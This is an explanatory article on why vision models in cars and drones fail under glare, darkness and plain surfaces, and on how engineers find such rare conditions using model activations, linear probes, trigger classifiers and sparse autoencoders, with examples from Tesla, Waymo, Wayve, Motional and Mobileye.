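# Finding rare and unusual conditions where vision systems fail

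## Why vision models fail in rare conditions

Cars, drones and robots use cameras to work out what is around them, usually with a neural network that interprets the pictures. The network does well on most pictures, but its errors tend to occur in uncommon conditions, such as a low sun in the lens, a deep shadow across the road or a blank wall that fills the view. Tests on ordinary recordings contain few or no such moments, so a developer can measure a high average score and still know little about how the network performs in them. Engineers therefore search large image collections for these conditions, using the network's internal numbers, and compare what they find with the network's mistakes.

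### From pixels to embeddings

A perception model is a neural network that turns camera images into a description of the scene. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, commonly between 0 and 255, so a 1920 by 1080 image gives the model about 6.2 million numbers. Depending on the job, the output may be boxes around cars and pedestrians, a distance for every pixel, or a map of free space, meaning the ground a vehicle can cross without hitting anything.

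The network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the result, often after replacing negative values with zero. With that replacement, the unit's output is a = max(0, w·x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the weights and b the constant. The number a is the unit's activation for a given image. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs on example images with the correct answers and adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the average error.

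After training, some units have high activations whenever the image contains a recognisable property, or feature, such as a vertical edge, a wheel or open sky. Often a feature corresponds to a weighted combination of many units rather than to a single unit, and researchers call this combination a direction in the space of activations. The full list of activations from one layer, perhaps a thousand numbers, is an embedding, a compact summary of the image or of one object in it. Images with similar content usually have embeddings that lie close together, so it is possible to search millions of images by comparing their embeddings. Which images count as similar depends on the training. A network that learned to recognise cars in any light may have learned to discard information about lighting, which would make embeddings from its later layers a poor way to find images with glare.

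### Too much light and too little

Each pixel of a camera sensor converts the light it collects during an exposure into a number, up to a maximum value. A pixel that reaches the maximum is saturated, and more light does not change its value. It is 255 whether the source is a white van in sunshine or the sun itself. Later processing cannot recover detail in a saturated region because the sensor never recorded it. Light from a low sun also scatters inside the lens, especially off dust and smears, which lowers contrast in parts of the image that are not saturated.

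Darkness makes vision models fail by lowering the ratio of signal to noise in the image. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average fluctuates by about √N, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of N/√N = √N. Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 10% darker than the road behind it. With 10,000 photons per pixel, the difference is 1,000 photons against a fluctuation of 100, and the outline is clear. With 25 photons, the difference is 2.5 against a fluctuation of 5, so the coat is lost in the noise even before the camera's electronics add more. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

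A single frame can also contain both extremes. At the mouth of a tunnel, an exposure that keeps the detail in the sunlit road outside leaves the walls nearly black, and one set for the walls turns the exit solid white.

### Plain surfaces

A surface with little visible variation, such as a blank wall or the side of a white truck, has a homogeneous texture, and many papers call it textureless. Its distance is hard to estimate from images even when the exposure is perfect, because most methods depend on telling one spot from another.

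Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side. A nearby point appears at different positions in the two images, and a distant point at almost the same position. The shift, d, gives the distance Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. With f = 700 pixels and B = 12 centimetres, a shift of 42 pixels means 2 metres and a shift of 14 pixels means 6 metres. To find the shift, a program takes a small patch of the left image, slides it along the same row of the right image and adds up the brightness differences at each position. On a chipped brick, the sum drops sharply at one position. On a white wall, the sum is nearly the same everywhere, so sensor noise determines which position has the lowest. If every shift from 14 to 42 pixels fits about equally well, the wall could be anywhere between 2 and 6 metres away. A chain-link fence repeats the same pattern,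 so several separate positions fit very well. Glare can make a textured surface as hard to match as the white wall, because saturated regions are also uniform.

Stereo programs handle this by estimating distances across a surface from the distances at its edges, which works as long as the edges are in view.

A single image does not determine distance, because an object twice as large and twice as far away produces the same picture. A learned single-camera depth model therefore has to rely on context, such as where a wall meets the floor, how parallel lines converge, and how large a door normally is. When a blank wall fills the frame, that context is missing, and the model predicts whatever depth was usual for blank regions in its training data. In outdoor pictures, large, pale, even regions are mostly sky, so a model could plausibly place the side of a white truck much too far away. This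 explanation is a guess that a developer would have to test before acting on it.

The drone maker Skydio lists both problems among the limits of its R10 drone. Direct sunlight through a window, strong LEDs or reflections can saturate parts of the image. The drone may have difficulty detecting and avoiding glass, mirrors, glossy walls and uniform surfaces, and may miss very thin objects and repeating patterns. Bright, even light on a plain wall combines the two problems because it washes out what little contrast the wall had.

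Besides detecting obstacles, the R10 uses its cameras to estimate its own movement. It tracks points from image to image and combines them with motion sensor data, a technique known as visual-inertial odometry. If it loses reliable navigation, it may switch to a mode in which it no longer holds its position and a pilot has to fly it. Without pilot input, it may begin an emergency landing after a short delay. Skydio gives no failure rates for these problems, so the list shows where to look for failures but not how often they occur.

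Skydio has known about these conditions for years. In *Tackling Extreme Visual Conditions for Autonomous UAVs In the Wild* (2020), Martiros, then the company's head of autonomy, listed extreme glare, shadows, and textureless walls and ceilings among the hazards for earlier Skydio drones. He also explained why more data had not solved the problem. One drone model had captured billions of images, but people cannot label the distance of every pixel by hand. The usual substitute is to train without labels, by rewarding depth estimates that make two views of the same scene agree in brightness. Martiros reported that this check failed. On a plain wall, for example, almost any depth makes the views agree. One partial remedy was to paint artificial suns into real photographs and penalise the vision model when its output changed.

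### Rare, out-of-distribution, difficult, systematically wrong

Engineers call situations like these edge cases or corner cases. Some authors reserve "edge case" for one condition at an extreme, such as very low visibility, and "corner case" for a difficult combination of ordinary ones, such as moderate rain on a bend in dense traffic. Most use the two terms interchangeably. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, found no agreed threshold for how rare an edge case must be. They adopt a definition of an edge case as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention and will occur "often enough in a full-scale deployed fleet to be a problem".

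That wording leaves room for four different ideas, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

A condition is rare if it seldom occurs where the system operates. A tree lying across a city street after a storm is rare, but a model may still handle it well if its developer has collected thousands of pictures of fallen trees.

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the model was trained on. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) use this idea to define a corner case as an image x with label y whose probability density in the training data is close to zero, P(x, y) ≈ 0. For example, heavy snow is out-of-distribution for a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes without bad weather, even in a town where it snows every week of the winter. The researchers accept that snow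 stops being a corner case once a developer adds snow pictures to the training set, even if the model still handles snow badly. A model can also handle an out-of-distribution input correctly.

How difficult an image is depends on the evidence it contains. A pedestrian almost hidden behind a parked car is hard for any model or human driver to detect, but this situation is common, and large driving datasets contain many examples of it.

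A model is systematically wrong when it repeatedly errs on inputs that share a describable property. For example, a depth model might place every blank white wall two metres too far away. A group of inputs like this is called an error slice. Another model could make just as many errors but have no error slice, because its errors are scattered over all kinds of images. The distinction matters for repair because errors with a shared property often have a shared cause. Safety engineers ultimately want to find systematic errors. Rarity, unfamiliarity and difficulty are clues to where these errors might be, but they can mislead. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of a strange object far from any drivable area, which is an anomaly but doesn't affect the car.

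Another way to sort edge cases is by what is unusual about them. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five levels.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The recorded values | Overexposure at a tunnel exit; a setting sun ahead; a leaf on the windscreen |
| Domain | The look or setting of the whole scene | Heavy snow; traffic on the left after a trip from the continent to Britain |
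| Object | One thing in the scene | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Known things in odd places or numbers | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration |
| Scenario | A course of events over several frames | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The levels are ordered by how hard the anomalies are to detect in theory, not by how dangerous they are, so blinding sun is at the lowest level. Plain surfaces fit the scheme badly. The side of a white truck is a familiar object in a normal place with valid pixel values, and none of the group's examples is a plain surface. Schmidt and colleagues criticize such lists more broadly for being based on what people find hard rather than on what the training data cover. They point out that a traffic jam counts as a scene-level anomaly, yet the Level 3 driving systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive without the driver's constant attention,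 operate only in traffic jams.

### Why random testing misses them

Suppose a condition occurs in 1 of every 10,000 frames, and a developer draws 20,000 frames at random as a test set. On average, the set will contain two frames with the condition, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 13.5%.

Suppose a condition appears in 1 of every 10,000 frames and the model fails on half of those frames. These failures lower overall accuracy by 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points. For a model that is right on 95% of frames, random sampling alone moves the score on a 20,000-frame test by about 0.15 percentage points, some thirty times as much, so the failure can't be detected from overall accuracy. Checking individual errors would not reliably find it either, because a test set of this size contains one such failure on average, and about 37% of such sets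 contain none.

Measuring failures in a rare condition with a larger random test set takes a lot of labeling. To estimate a model's failure rate in the condition to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 96 frames that show it. If the condition appears in 1 in 10,000 frames, the developer has to label roughly 960,000 random frames to get that many. A developer who can find the relevant frames directly has to label only about a hundred.

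A test set drawn from real recordings is even more likely to miss the condition, because the calculation treats frames as independent draws, while glare in a video lasts from one frame to the next. If the 20,000 frames come from 200 clips of 100 frames each, and the condition fills a whole clip when it occurs, about 98% of test sets contain no example of it.

At the same frequency on the road, a car that processes ten frames a second would see the condition in three or four of its 36,000 frames an hour, on average. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, would see it in about 360,000 frames a day. The imbalance affects training as well as testing, because a condition that makes up one ten-thousandth of the training examples contributes about that share of the average error that training reduces. Rahmani and colleagues write that datasets full of common situations produce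 systems optimised for routine.

### The US investigation of Tesla

Reduced visibility is not especially rare. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, behaves in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD requires a human driver to supervise it and relies on cameras alone, since Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. NHTSA opened the case with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes. In one crash, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

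On March 18, 2026, the agency closed this preliminary evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, after which it can seek a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death. The investigation now centers on what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software that should detect when the cameras can no longer work properly and warn the driver in time. This is a form of failure prediction, which means estimating whether a model's output will be wrong for a given input. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

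Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. The company concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The new stage of the investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and includes six more incidents, according to NHTSA's opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

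NHTSA has raised these as concerns but has not found a defect. The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the summaries don't include the distance FSD covered in glare or fog without a crash. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter with 24 requests, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". It excludes conditions the vehicle can overcome itself, such as ordinary rain with wipers and darkness with headlights. In Request 15, the agency asks how many examples in the training, validation and test sets show fog, glare or dust, and how often two versions of the detection software raised false alarms or missed a degraded state.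 Glare is common and difficult for cameras, but only those counts can settle whether it was out-of-distribution for Tesla's software.

The letter also asks for tests of "direct photon counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates degradation from glare. Working from less processed sensor data can preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from a pixel that has already saturated.

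Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the details of each crash and changes to the system. The extension did not cover Request 15. The investigation appears to be still open in late 2026, with no recall or closure reported in the news since.

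## Searching a dataset for a known condition

A condition is easiest to search for when someone can already name it. Suppose a model misses a tyre lying in the lane, the driver sends in three pictures of it, and the developer wants three hundred more pictures of tyres, in other light and on other roads. The company's recordings probably contain some, but nobody has labelled them, because the people who wrote the labelling instructions didn't think of tyres. The developer can use the model's activations to find them without labels.

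### The procedure

The developer picks one layer of the perception model, runs every image through the model and stores that layer's activations. In many vision models these form a grid. A late layer might divide a 1920 by 1080 image into 60 by 34 positions, each standing for a patch about 32 pixels wide, with the same 512 units at every position. That is about a million numbers per image, or 2 terabytes for a million images at two bytes a number. To reduce this, the developer pools the grid by replacing each unit's 2,040 values with their average or maximum. This leaves an embedding of 512 numbers per image, or 1 gigabyte for a million images.

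A short program then scores every embedding for the condition, sorts the images by score, and keeps the top few hundred or all those above a threshold. A person checks these images and removes the wrong ones. Running the model over the whole collection takes the most computation, but it happens only once, so each new search takes little.

### Three ways to score an image

The crudest score is the activation of one unit. If a unit's activation is high whenever a hard shadow crosses the road, sorting by it puts images with such shadows first, and the developer needs only enough examples to find the unit. But few conditions have a unit that responds to them alone, and one that responds to shadows may also respond to fresh tarmac. The developer can instead sort by a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations with a few active features from a large learned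 dictionary.

With a single example image, the developer can rank by similarity instead. If h is the embedding of an image and e is the embedding of the example, their cosine similarity is

s = (h · e) / (|h| |e|),

which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The trouble is that an embedding covers everything in the picture. A photograph of a tyre on a wet motorway at dusk will mostly retrieve wet motorways at dusk.

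One remedy is to store an embedding for each object rather than each image. Waymo's *Seeing is Knowing* (2020) describes a catalogue built this way, with billions of objects from the logs of the company's self-driving cars. Engineers could search it with a photo from the internet or even a drawing of a cactus. Previously, to find people on scooters, they might have filtered for objects of a certain height moving at up to 20 miles an hour, which also returned many other things. Object embeddings exclude most of the background, but the catalogue has no entry for an obstacle the system never detected, which is a serious gap for developers looking for missed obstacles.

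A linear probe needs more examples and makes better use of them. It is a small classifier that computes

s = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b so that images with the condition score high and images without it score low. If the negative examples include wet motorways without tyres, the probe learns to ignore wet motorways. Both of the simpler scores are special cases. Ranking by one unit means setting that unit's weight to 1 and all others to 0, and ranking by similarity means using the example's embedding as the weights, once all embeddings have the same length.

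A probe with 512 weights can almost always separate 30 training images perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its performance on new images counts. If it does well on those, the layer contains information about the condition, though the model may not use it.

### Why a small obstacle can disappear

Average pooling can hide a small obstacle. Suppose a probe scores each of an image's 2,040 positions separately, and in an ordinary image the scores are random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A distant tyre fills one position and raises the score there to 6. This raises the image's average score by 6/2,040, or about 0.003, but noise alone moves the average by about 1/√2,040, or 0.022, from one image to the next, so the average doesn't reveal the tyre. The maximum does, because it is 6 in this image and usually about 3.4 in an image without a tyre.

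Thin fog, by contrast, is easier to detect from the average score. If it adds 0.2 to the score at every position, the average rises by nine times its normal variation, but the maximum rises by only 0.2, which is less than its normal variation. In a real network, neighbouring positions have similar noise, so the average would be less reliable than in this example, but the maximum should still work better for small objects and the average for conditions that fill the frame. The maximum can also cause false alarms. If each position has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a spuriously high score, about 18% of images will contain at least one.

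The order of the steps matters too. Taking each unit's maximum across positions before applying the probe can combine the round outline of a traffic sign with black rubber from a parked car, producing the embedding of a tyre that isn't in the picture. Scoring each position first and keeping the highest score avoids this, but requires processing the full grid.

The choice of layer limits what a probe can detect, however the features are pooled. A tyre 16 pixels wide covers a quarter of a 32-pixel patch, but four whole patches in an earlier layer with 8-pixel patches. Earlier layers also keep more information about brightness and texture, though they are less useful for distinguishing a tyre from a manhole cover. Later layers are better for this if distinguishing the two helped the model during training. But they may discard small dark shapes on tarmac, just as they may discard lighting, and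 a probe on a late layer would then miss the same tyres as the model. A practical way to choose a layer is to train the same probe on several and compare the results on images held back from training.

### Tesla's trigger classifiers

A carmaker can also run the probe in its customers' cars to search images it has never stored. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025) describes a scheme for this. It is a European patent that Tesla applied for in 2019, when Karpathy led its AI work, and received in May 2025.

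The engineers start from something the network handles badly, such as a tunnel exit or a tyre on the road. They collect examples with and without it (Karpathy mentions sets of 100, 500 or 1,000). They feed these to a copy of the network that the cars already run, record the output of an intermediate layer, such as the second to last, and train a small classifier on that output. They can also train one classifier per layer and compare the classifiers' accuracy on a validation set, because some conditions need an earlier layer than others.

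The result is a trigger classifier, a probe that runs on a deployed vehicle and selects which recordings to send back. Its simplest form is a list of weights and a constant. For a layer with 1,024 outputs, that is 1,025 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes, which Tesla can send over the air without changing the driving software. The car already computes the layer's activations, so the classifier adds only one multiplication and one addition per weight for each image. For small targets such as shopping carts and animals, Karpathy proposes applying the classifier at every position in the image.

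The car uploads a recording when the score passes a threshold. In Karpathy's example, scores range from −1 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so a frame that scores 0.7 for "tunnel exit" goes to Tesla. Other conditions limit how many recordings the car uploads and how repetitive they are, such as allowing at most one upload every 30 minutes, or uploads only at dawn and dusk. At Tesla, people or a more accurate model discard the false alarms and label the rest. The engineers add these images to the training set, train a new network and send it to the cars. Tesla then trains new trigger classifiers to replace the old ones, whose weights apply to the old network's activations.

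Karpathy also describes a way to collect examples that the classifier misses. A classifier trained on a hundred tyres may fail to recognise a tyre from an unusual angle. If enough cars report a tyre in the same place, Tesla's server can request the recording from any car nearby, regardless of its classifier's score.

The patent is evidence that Tesla had worked out this method by 2019 and thought it worth protecting, but not that Tesla's cars run it in this form. Karpathy presents most of the steps as optional and the numbers as examples. He says the retrained network will be more accurate but gives no measurements to support this.

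*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an older account, comes closer to describing practice. It summarises a talk in which Karpathy explained how Tesla dealt with stop signs partly hidden by leaves. One way the engineers knew that the system had trouble with these signs was that the boxes it drew around them flickered. They trained a detector on images they already had, sent it to the fleet to find and return similar images, and used the tens of thousands they received to improve the model. The summary leaves out how many of those images really showed hidden signs, how much the model improved, and whether the detector read an intermediate layer. Tesla still appears to use triggers of some kind. In its report on a Tesla presentation from October 2025, the electric-car site EVBase mentioned "smart data triggers" for rare cases but didn't explain how they work.

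### Rules from a runway model

Feature-guided analysis, a related technique, has published accuracy figures. Its inventors tested it on TaxiNet, a Boeing model that uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway, and on YOLOv4-Tiny, a small object detector they trained on street scenes.

People first mark whether each image contains a feature, such as a shadow. A program then builds a decision tree by splitting the images according to whether one unit's activation is above or below some value. It splits the resulting groups by another unit, and continues until every image in a group has the feature or none does. The path to such a group is a rule, such as "if unit 15's activation is at most 0.68 and unit 9's is at most 0.34, the feature is present." Such a rule selects a box-shaped region in the space of activations, whereas a linear probe measures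 position along one direction in that space.

The inventors used half of their 450 runway images and half of their 4,000 street images to build the rules, and the rest to check them. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reprints the results, some of which appear below. Precision is the share of returned images that have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that the rule returns.

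| Model | Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Shadow present | 3 | 100% | 69.2% |
| TaxiNet | Dark skid marks | 2 | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| TaxiNet | Centre line absent | 2 | 100% | 12.0% |
| TaxiNet | Aircraft on the centre line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Vehicle present | 20 | 91% | 59% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian present | 25 | 70% | 35% |
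| YOLOv4-Tiny | Parked vehicle present | 10 | 71% | 20% |

Three conditions were enough to find most of the shadows. The search also helped with debugging by revealing that TaxiNet performed poorly on images with shadows or dark skid marks. But the rule for a missing centre line, the model's main cue, found only 12% of cases. Average recall was 62% for TaxiNet and 32% for the street detector.

The perfect precision on shadows was also measured on few images. Zero false alarms in 225 shadow-free images would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. Fewer than 225 of the checking images were free of shadows, so the upper limit is higher. All the runway images showed cloudy daytime weather with good visibility, so the study provides no evidence on glare or fog.

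Formica and colleagues couldn't rerun either experiment, because TaxiNet is proprietary and the inventors had not shared their retrained detector. They rewrote the method and applied it to handwritten digits and microscope images of lymphoma. Precision averaged above 99% on all five networks they compared, but recall depended heavily on the network. Average recall was 60% and 82% on two digit networks, and 46% and 84% on two lymphoma networks. Training the same lymphoma network on different splits of the same data changed average recall by up to 23 percentage points. A developer who retrains a perception model should therefore expect to rebuild its search filters and check their recall again.

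Several rules combined find more of the images that have a feature than a single rule does. Because the paths through a decision tree never overlap, the recall of "rule A or rule B" is the sum of their recalls. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga et al., 2026) combined the ten best rules for each feature. Recall on new images rose by about 26 points for digits and 31 for lymphoma, while precision fell by less than one point. However, none of the features was rare, since each digit makes up roughly a tenth of its dataset and each type of lymphoma roughly a third.

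### Ninety frames among ten thousand

When a condition is rare, a filter with a low false-alarm rate can still return mostly wrong frames. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 frames show the condition. A filter with 90% recall finds 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 frames, it returns 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 returned frames are then correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

This is a good result for a search because filtering raised the share of frames showing the condition from one in 10,000 to one in 112, an 89-fold enrichment. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each frame would need 556 hours for the whole collection but less than six for the filtered set.

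In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share π of frames that show the condition,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, the enrichment is close to r/f, here 90. Reducing false alarms therefore improves precision much more than catching the last few cases does. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.3%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 1.0%.

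Ranking the frames by score helps because a threshold treats all 10,089 alike, although some scored far higher than others. If 50 of the 90 genuine frames are among the 250 highest-scoring, one in five of those 250 is genuine, and a reviewer can check them all in under ten minutes. The reviewer can then continue down the list until genuine frames become too rare to be worth the time.

A second pass with a slower, better model helps further. If that model also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, running it on only the 10,089 frames keeps 81 genuine frames and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 45%. That estimate is optimistic, because the false alarms that reach the second pass are the frames that most resemble the condition. If the second model uses the same embeddings as the first, it may well accept 20% of these false alarms, leaving 81 genuine frames among about 2,081, a precision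 of 3.9%. A second pass works best with information the first lacked, such as a full-resolution crop or the frames before and after.

A trigger classifier in a car has to be strict for the same reason. At ten frames a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. A limit of one upload per 30 minutes would reduce the traffic, but nearly every upload would be a false alarm. Karpathy's patent describes a better option: keeping only the highest-scoring recording from a given place within the last ten minutes.

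The ten frames that the first filter missed are much harder to deal with, because they lie among 989,911 rejected frames. A random sample of 10,000 rejected frames would contain, on average, 0.1 of the missed ones. A more practical check on recall is to run the filter on examples of the condition from another source, such as crash reports, and count how many it returns. The frames a filter finds tend to resemble the examples used to build it, so the model's failure rate on them may differ from its failure rate in the condition as a whole.

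*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched driving logs for unusual situations to build a public dataset. The search combined hand-written rules with language models that can read images. The rules used automatic labels, such as the positions and tracks of other road users, rather than activations. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original driving.

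A precision of 30% is far higher than in the worked example, but this search was easier because it covered eleven broad categories, including construction zones and debris on the road, instead of one narrow condition. The 0.03% that Xu and colleagues give as the frequency of such situations in daily driving is better read as a minimum, because the reviewers looked only at what the filter had kept.

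### Fleet searches in 2025 and 2026

Several developers now search with embeddings from large general-purpose models instead of their driving model's own activations. Mozley describes how Wayve, a self-driving company in London, does this in *How to Unlock Insights and Enable Discovery within Petabytes of Autonomous Driving Data*, a talk published in January 2026. Some of these models, such as CLIP, learned from pictures paired with text and place both in the same embedding space, so an engineer can type "a person falling off a bicycle" and retrieve the frames whose embeddings are closest to the phrase's embedding. Mozley showed two clips that Wayve had found with these methods, one of a bin in the road and one of a cyclist falling in front of the car in the dark.

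Some models handle changes in word order and viewpoint badly. For example, they may treat "a cyclist is in front of the car" and "we are behind a cyclist" differently, though both describe the same scene. To address this, Mozley uses a language model to rephrase the query, searches with every version and merges the results. Another model then rescores the retrieved scenes against the original query, as in the second pass described above.

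For conditions that need more accuracy, Wayve trains small classifiers on the stored embeddings. Mozley reports that 10 to 30 labelled examples per class are enough, and recommends checking accuracy, precision and recall by repeatedly holding back part of that set. Precision measured this way can be much higher than precision on the full dataset, where the condition is rarer. The filter from the worked example would have a precision of 98.9% on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but it had less than 1% on the million frames.

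Motional, another self-driving company, built a similar tool called Omnitag. Ho (2025) explains in *Technical Speaking* that a user starts with a handful of examples, and the tool suggests similar and dissimilar ones to refine the set. A small model trained on that set then tags all the stored embeddings. Motional also fine-tunes the general-purpose models on its own recordings to fit its roads and sensors. For a public dataset, nuReasoning, Motional selected 105 hours of unusual situations from 10,000 hours of human driving. *TraVEL* (2026), a method for searching driving videos, uses a test drawn from that dataset. It trains general-purpose embeddings to respond more to the car's own motion, which a search for hard braking or a swerve depends on.

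*Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, comes closest to the problem of obstacles that blend into their surroundings. It presents Meteor, a system of AI agents that looks for repeated failures, writes search queries for similar scenes and retrieves more examples. In the demonstration, the failures involve small, low obstacles with little contrast against the road. Neither Mobileye nor Ho reports precision or recall, and Mozley doesn't report them for Wayve's searches.

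General-purpose embeddings have an advantage for finding missed objects, because they may contain information that the driving model has discarded. They also stay valid when the developer retrains the driving model. But according to Mozley, they require too much computation to run in a car for now. They also carry no information about how the driving model represents a scene, so the developer has to run that model on the retrieved images to learn whether it fails on them.

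Waymo now also searches for bad driving, whatever condition caused it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic, which scans driving logs for problems. Engineers then train the driving software on better alternatives and test the result in simulation. By August 2026, rider feedback was also helping to select recordings, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). This kind of search can find conditions that no engineer thought to name, but it can miss a perception error that had no effect on the driving. The Critic also derives from the same large model as the driving software, so both could miss a condition that the large model represents badly.

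## Finding conditions nobody has named

The probes and filters above need a target, such as tyres or tunnel exits. A developer who knows only that a model is wrong on 5% of its test images has no target and no examples to train a probe on. The developer can instead take a long list of properties that the model responds to, find the ones that turn up unusually often in its errors, and look at the images to learn what those properties are. The list has to come from the model's activations, but the individual units, which are the obvious candidates, make a bad list.

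### Why single units are poor search terms

Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things, such as shadows and fresh tarmac, polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 512 units has only 512 numbers to describe each part of an image, but street scenes contain thousands of properties worth telling apart. The network can represent them all by giving each property its own direction in the 512-dimensional space, as long as the directions overlap little. There is room for many such directions, because two random ones typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√512, or 0.04. These small overlaps rarely cause confusion, since any one image shows only a few of the properties. As a result, every unit takes part in the directions of many properties. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal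 Features*, describe the same pattern in networks that control robots, where one quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several units.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, and hard shadow has the direction (1, 0), a plain wall has (0, 1) and glare has (0.6, 0.8). The first unit then activates strongly for both shadow and glare, and the second for both walls and glare, so neither unit separates glare from the other two.

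### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a longer list z, with one number for each feature in a learned dictionary, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from z:

z = TopK(ReLU(Wₑ(h − b) + c))

ĥ = W_d z + b

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the others to zero, so at most k features fire (have an activation above zero). Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.

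Training needs no labels. It adjusts the weights and constants to reduce the reconstruction loss L = |h − ĥ|², the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, averaged over a large collection of stored activations. Some designs replace TopK with a penalty λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) added to the loss, where a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

In the two-unit layer, let k = 1, let the constants be zero and let the encoder weights equal the three directions. An image gives h = (3.2, 3.9). The encoder computes 3.2 for shadow, 3.9 for wall and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 5.04 for glare. TopK keeps only glare, and the decoder returns 5.04 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.02, 4.03). The loss is about 0.05. Without a glare direction in the dictionary, the best single feature would be wall, the decoder would return (0, 3.9), and the loss would be 3.2² = 10.24. Training therefore tends to create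 a direction for glare if enough stored activations look like this one.

The answer could still be wrong. A shadow of strength 3.2 on a plain wall of strength 3.9 produces the same two activations, and this SAE would classify them as glare. Such coincidences are much rarer in a layer with hundreds of units, but an SAE always relies on the assumption that a few features explain each input.

### From errors to a name

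The developer first trains the SAE on stored activations, preferably treating each position in the image as a separate example. Averaging the positions can hide small things, as it does with a probe. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that averaging also affects how general the features are. In an earlier study, Swann and colleagues averaged all positions in a frame and found that at most one feature in ten was general, while most of the others fired only on a narrow set of recordings. Ahmed and colleagues trained on every position separately and found many features that kept their meaning in new recordings.

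Next, the developer runs the perception model on labelled images, marks each output as right or wrong, and counts how often each feature fires in the two groups. Suppose there are 200,000 images and the model is wrong on 10,000 of them. One feature fires on 100 images, of which 60 are errors. Its firing rate is 0.6% on errors and about 0.02% on correct outputs, a ratio of about 28. The model fails on 60% of the images where this feature fires, compared with 5% overall.

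Among thousands of features, some will coincide with errors by chance. If the error rate is 5% and each of 8,192 features fires on just three independent images, about one feature will have errors on all three, because 8,192 × 0.05³ ≈ 1. With five images each, the chance that any feature has errors on all five is only about 1 in 400. A handful of images can therefore be convincing evidence that a rare feature is linked to errors, provided that the developer counts clips rather than frames, since frames from the same clip are not independent.

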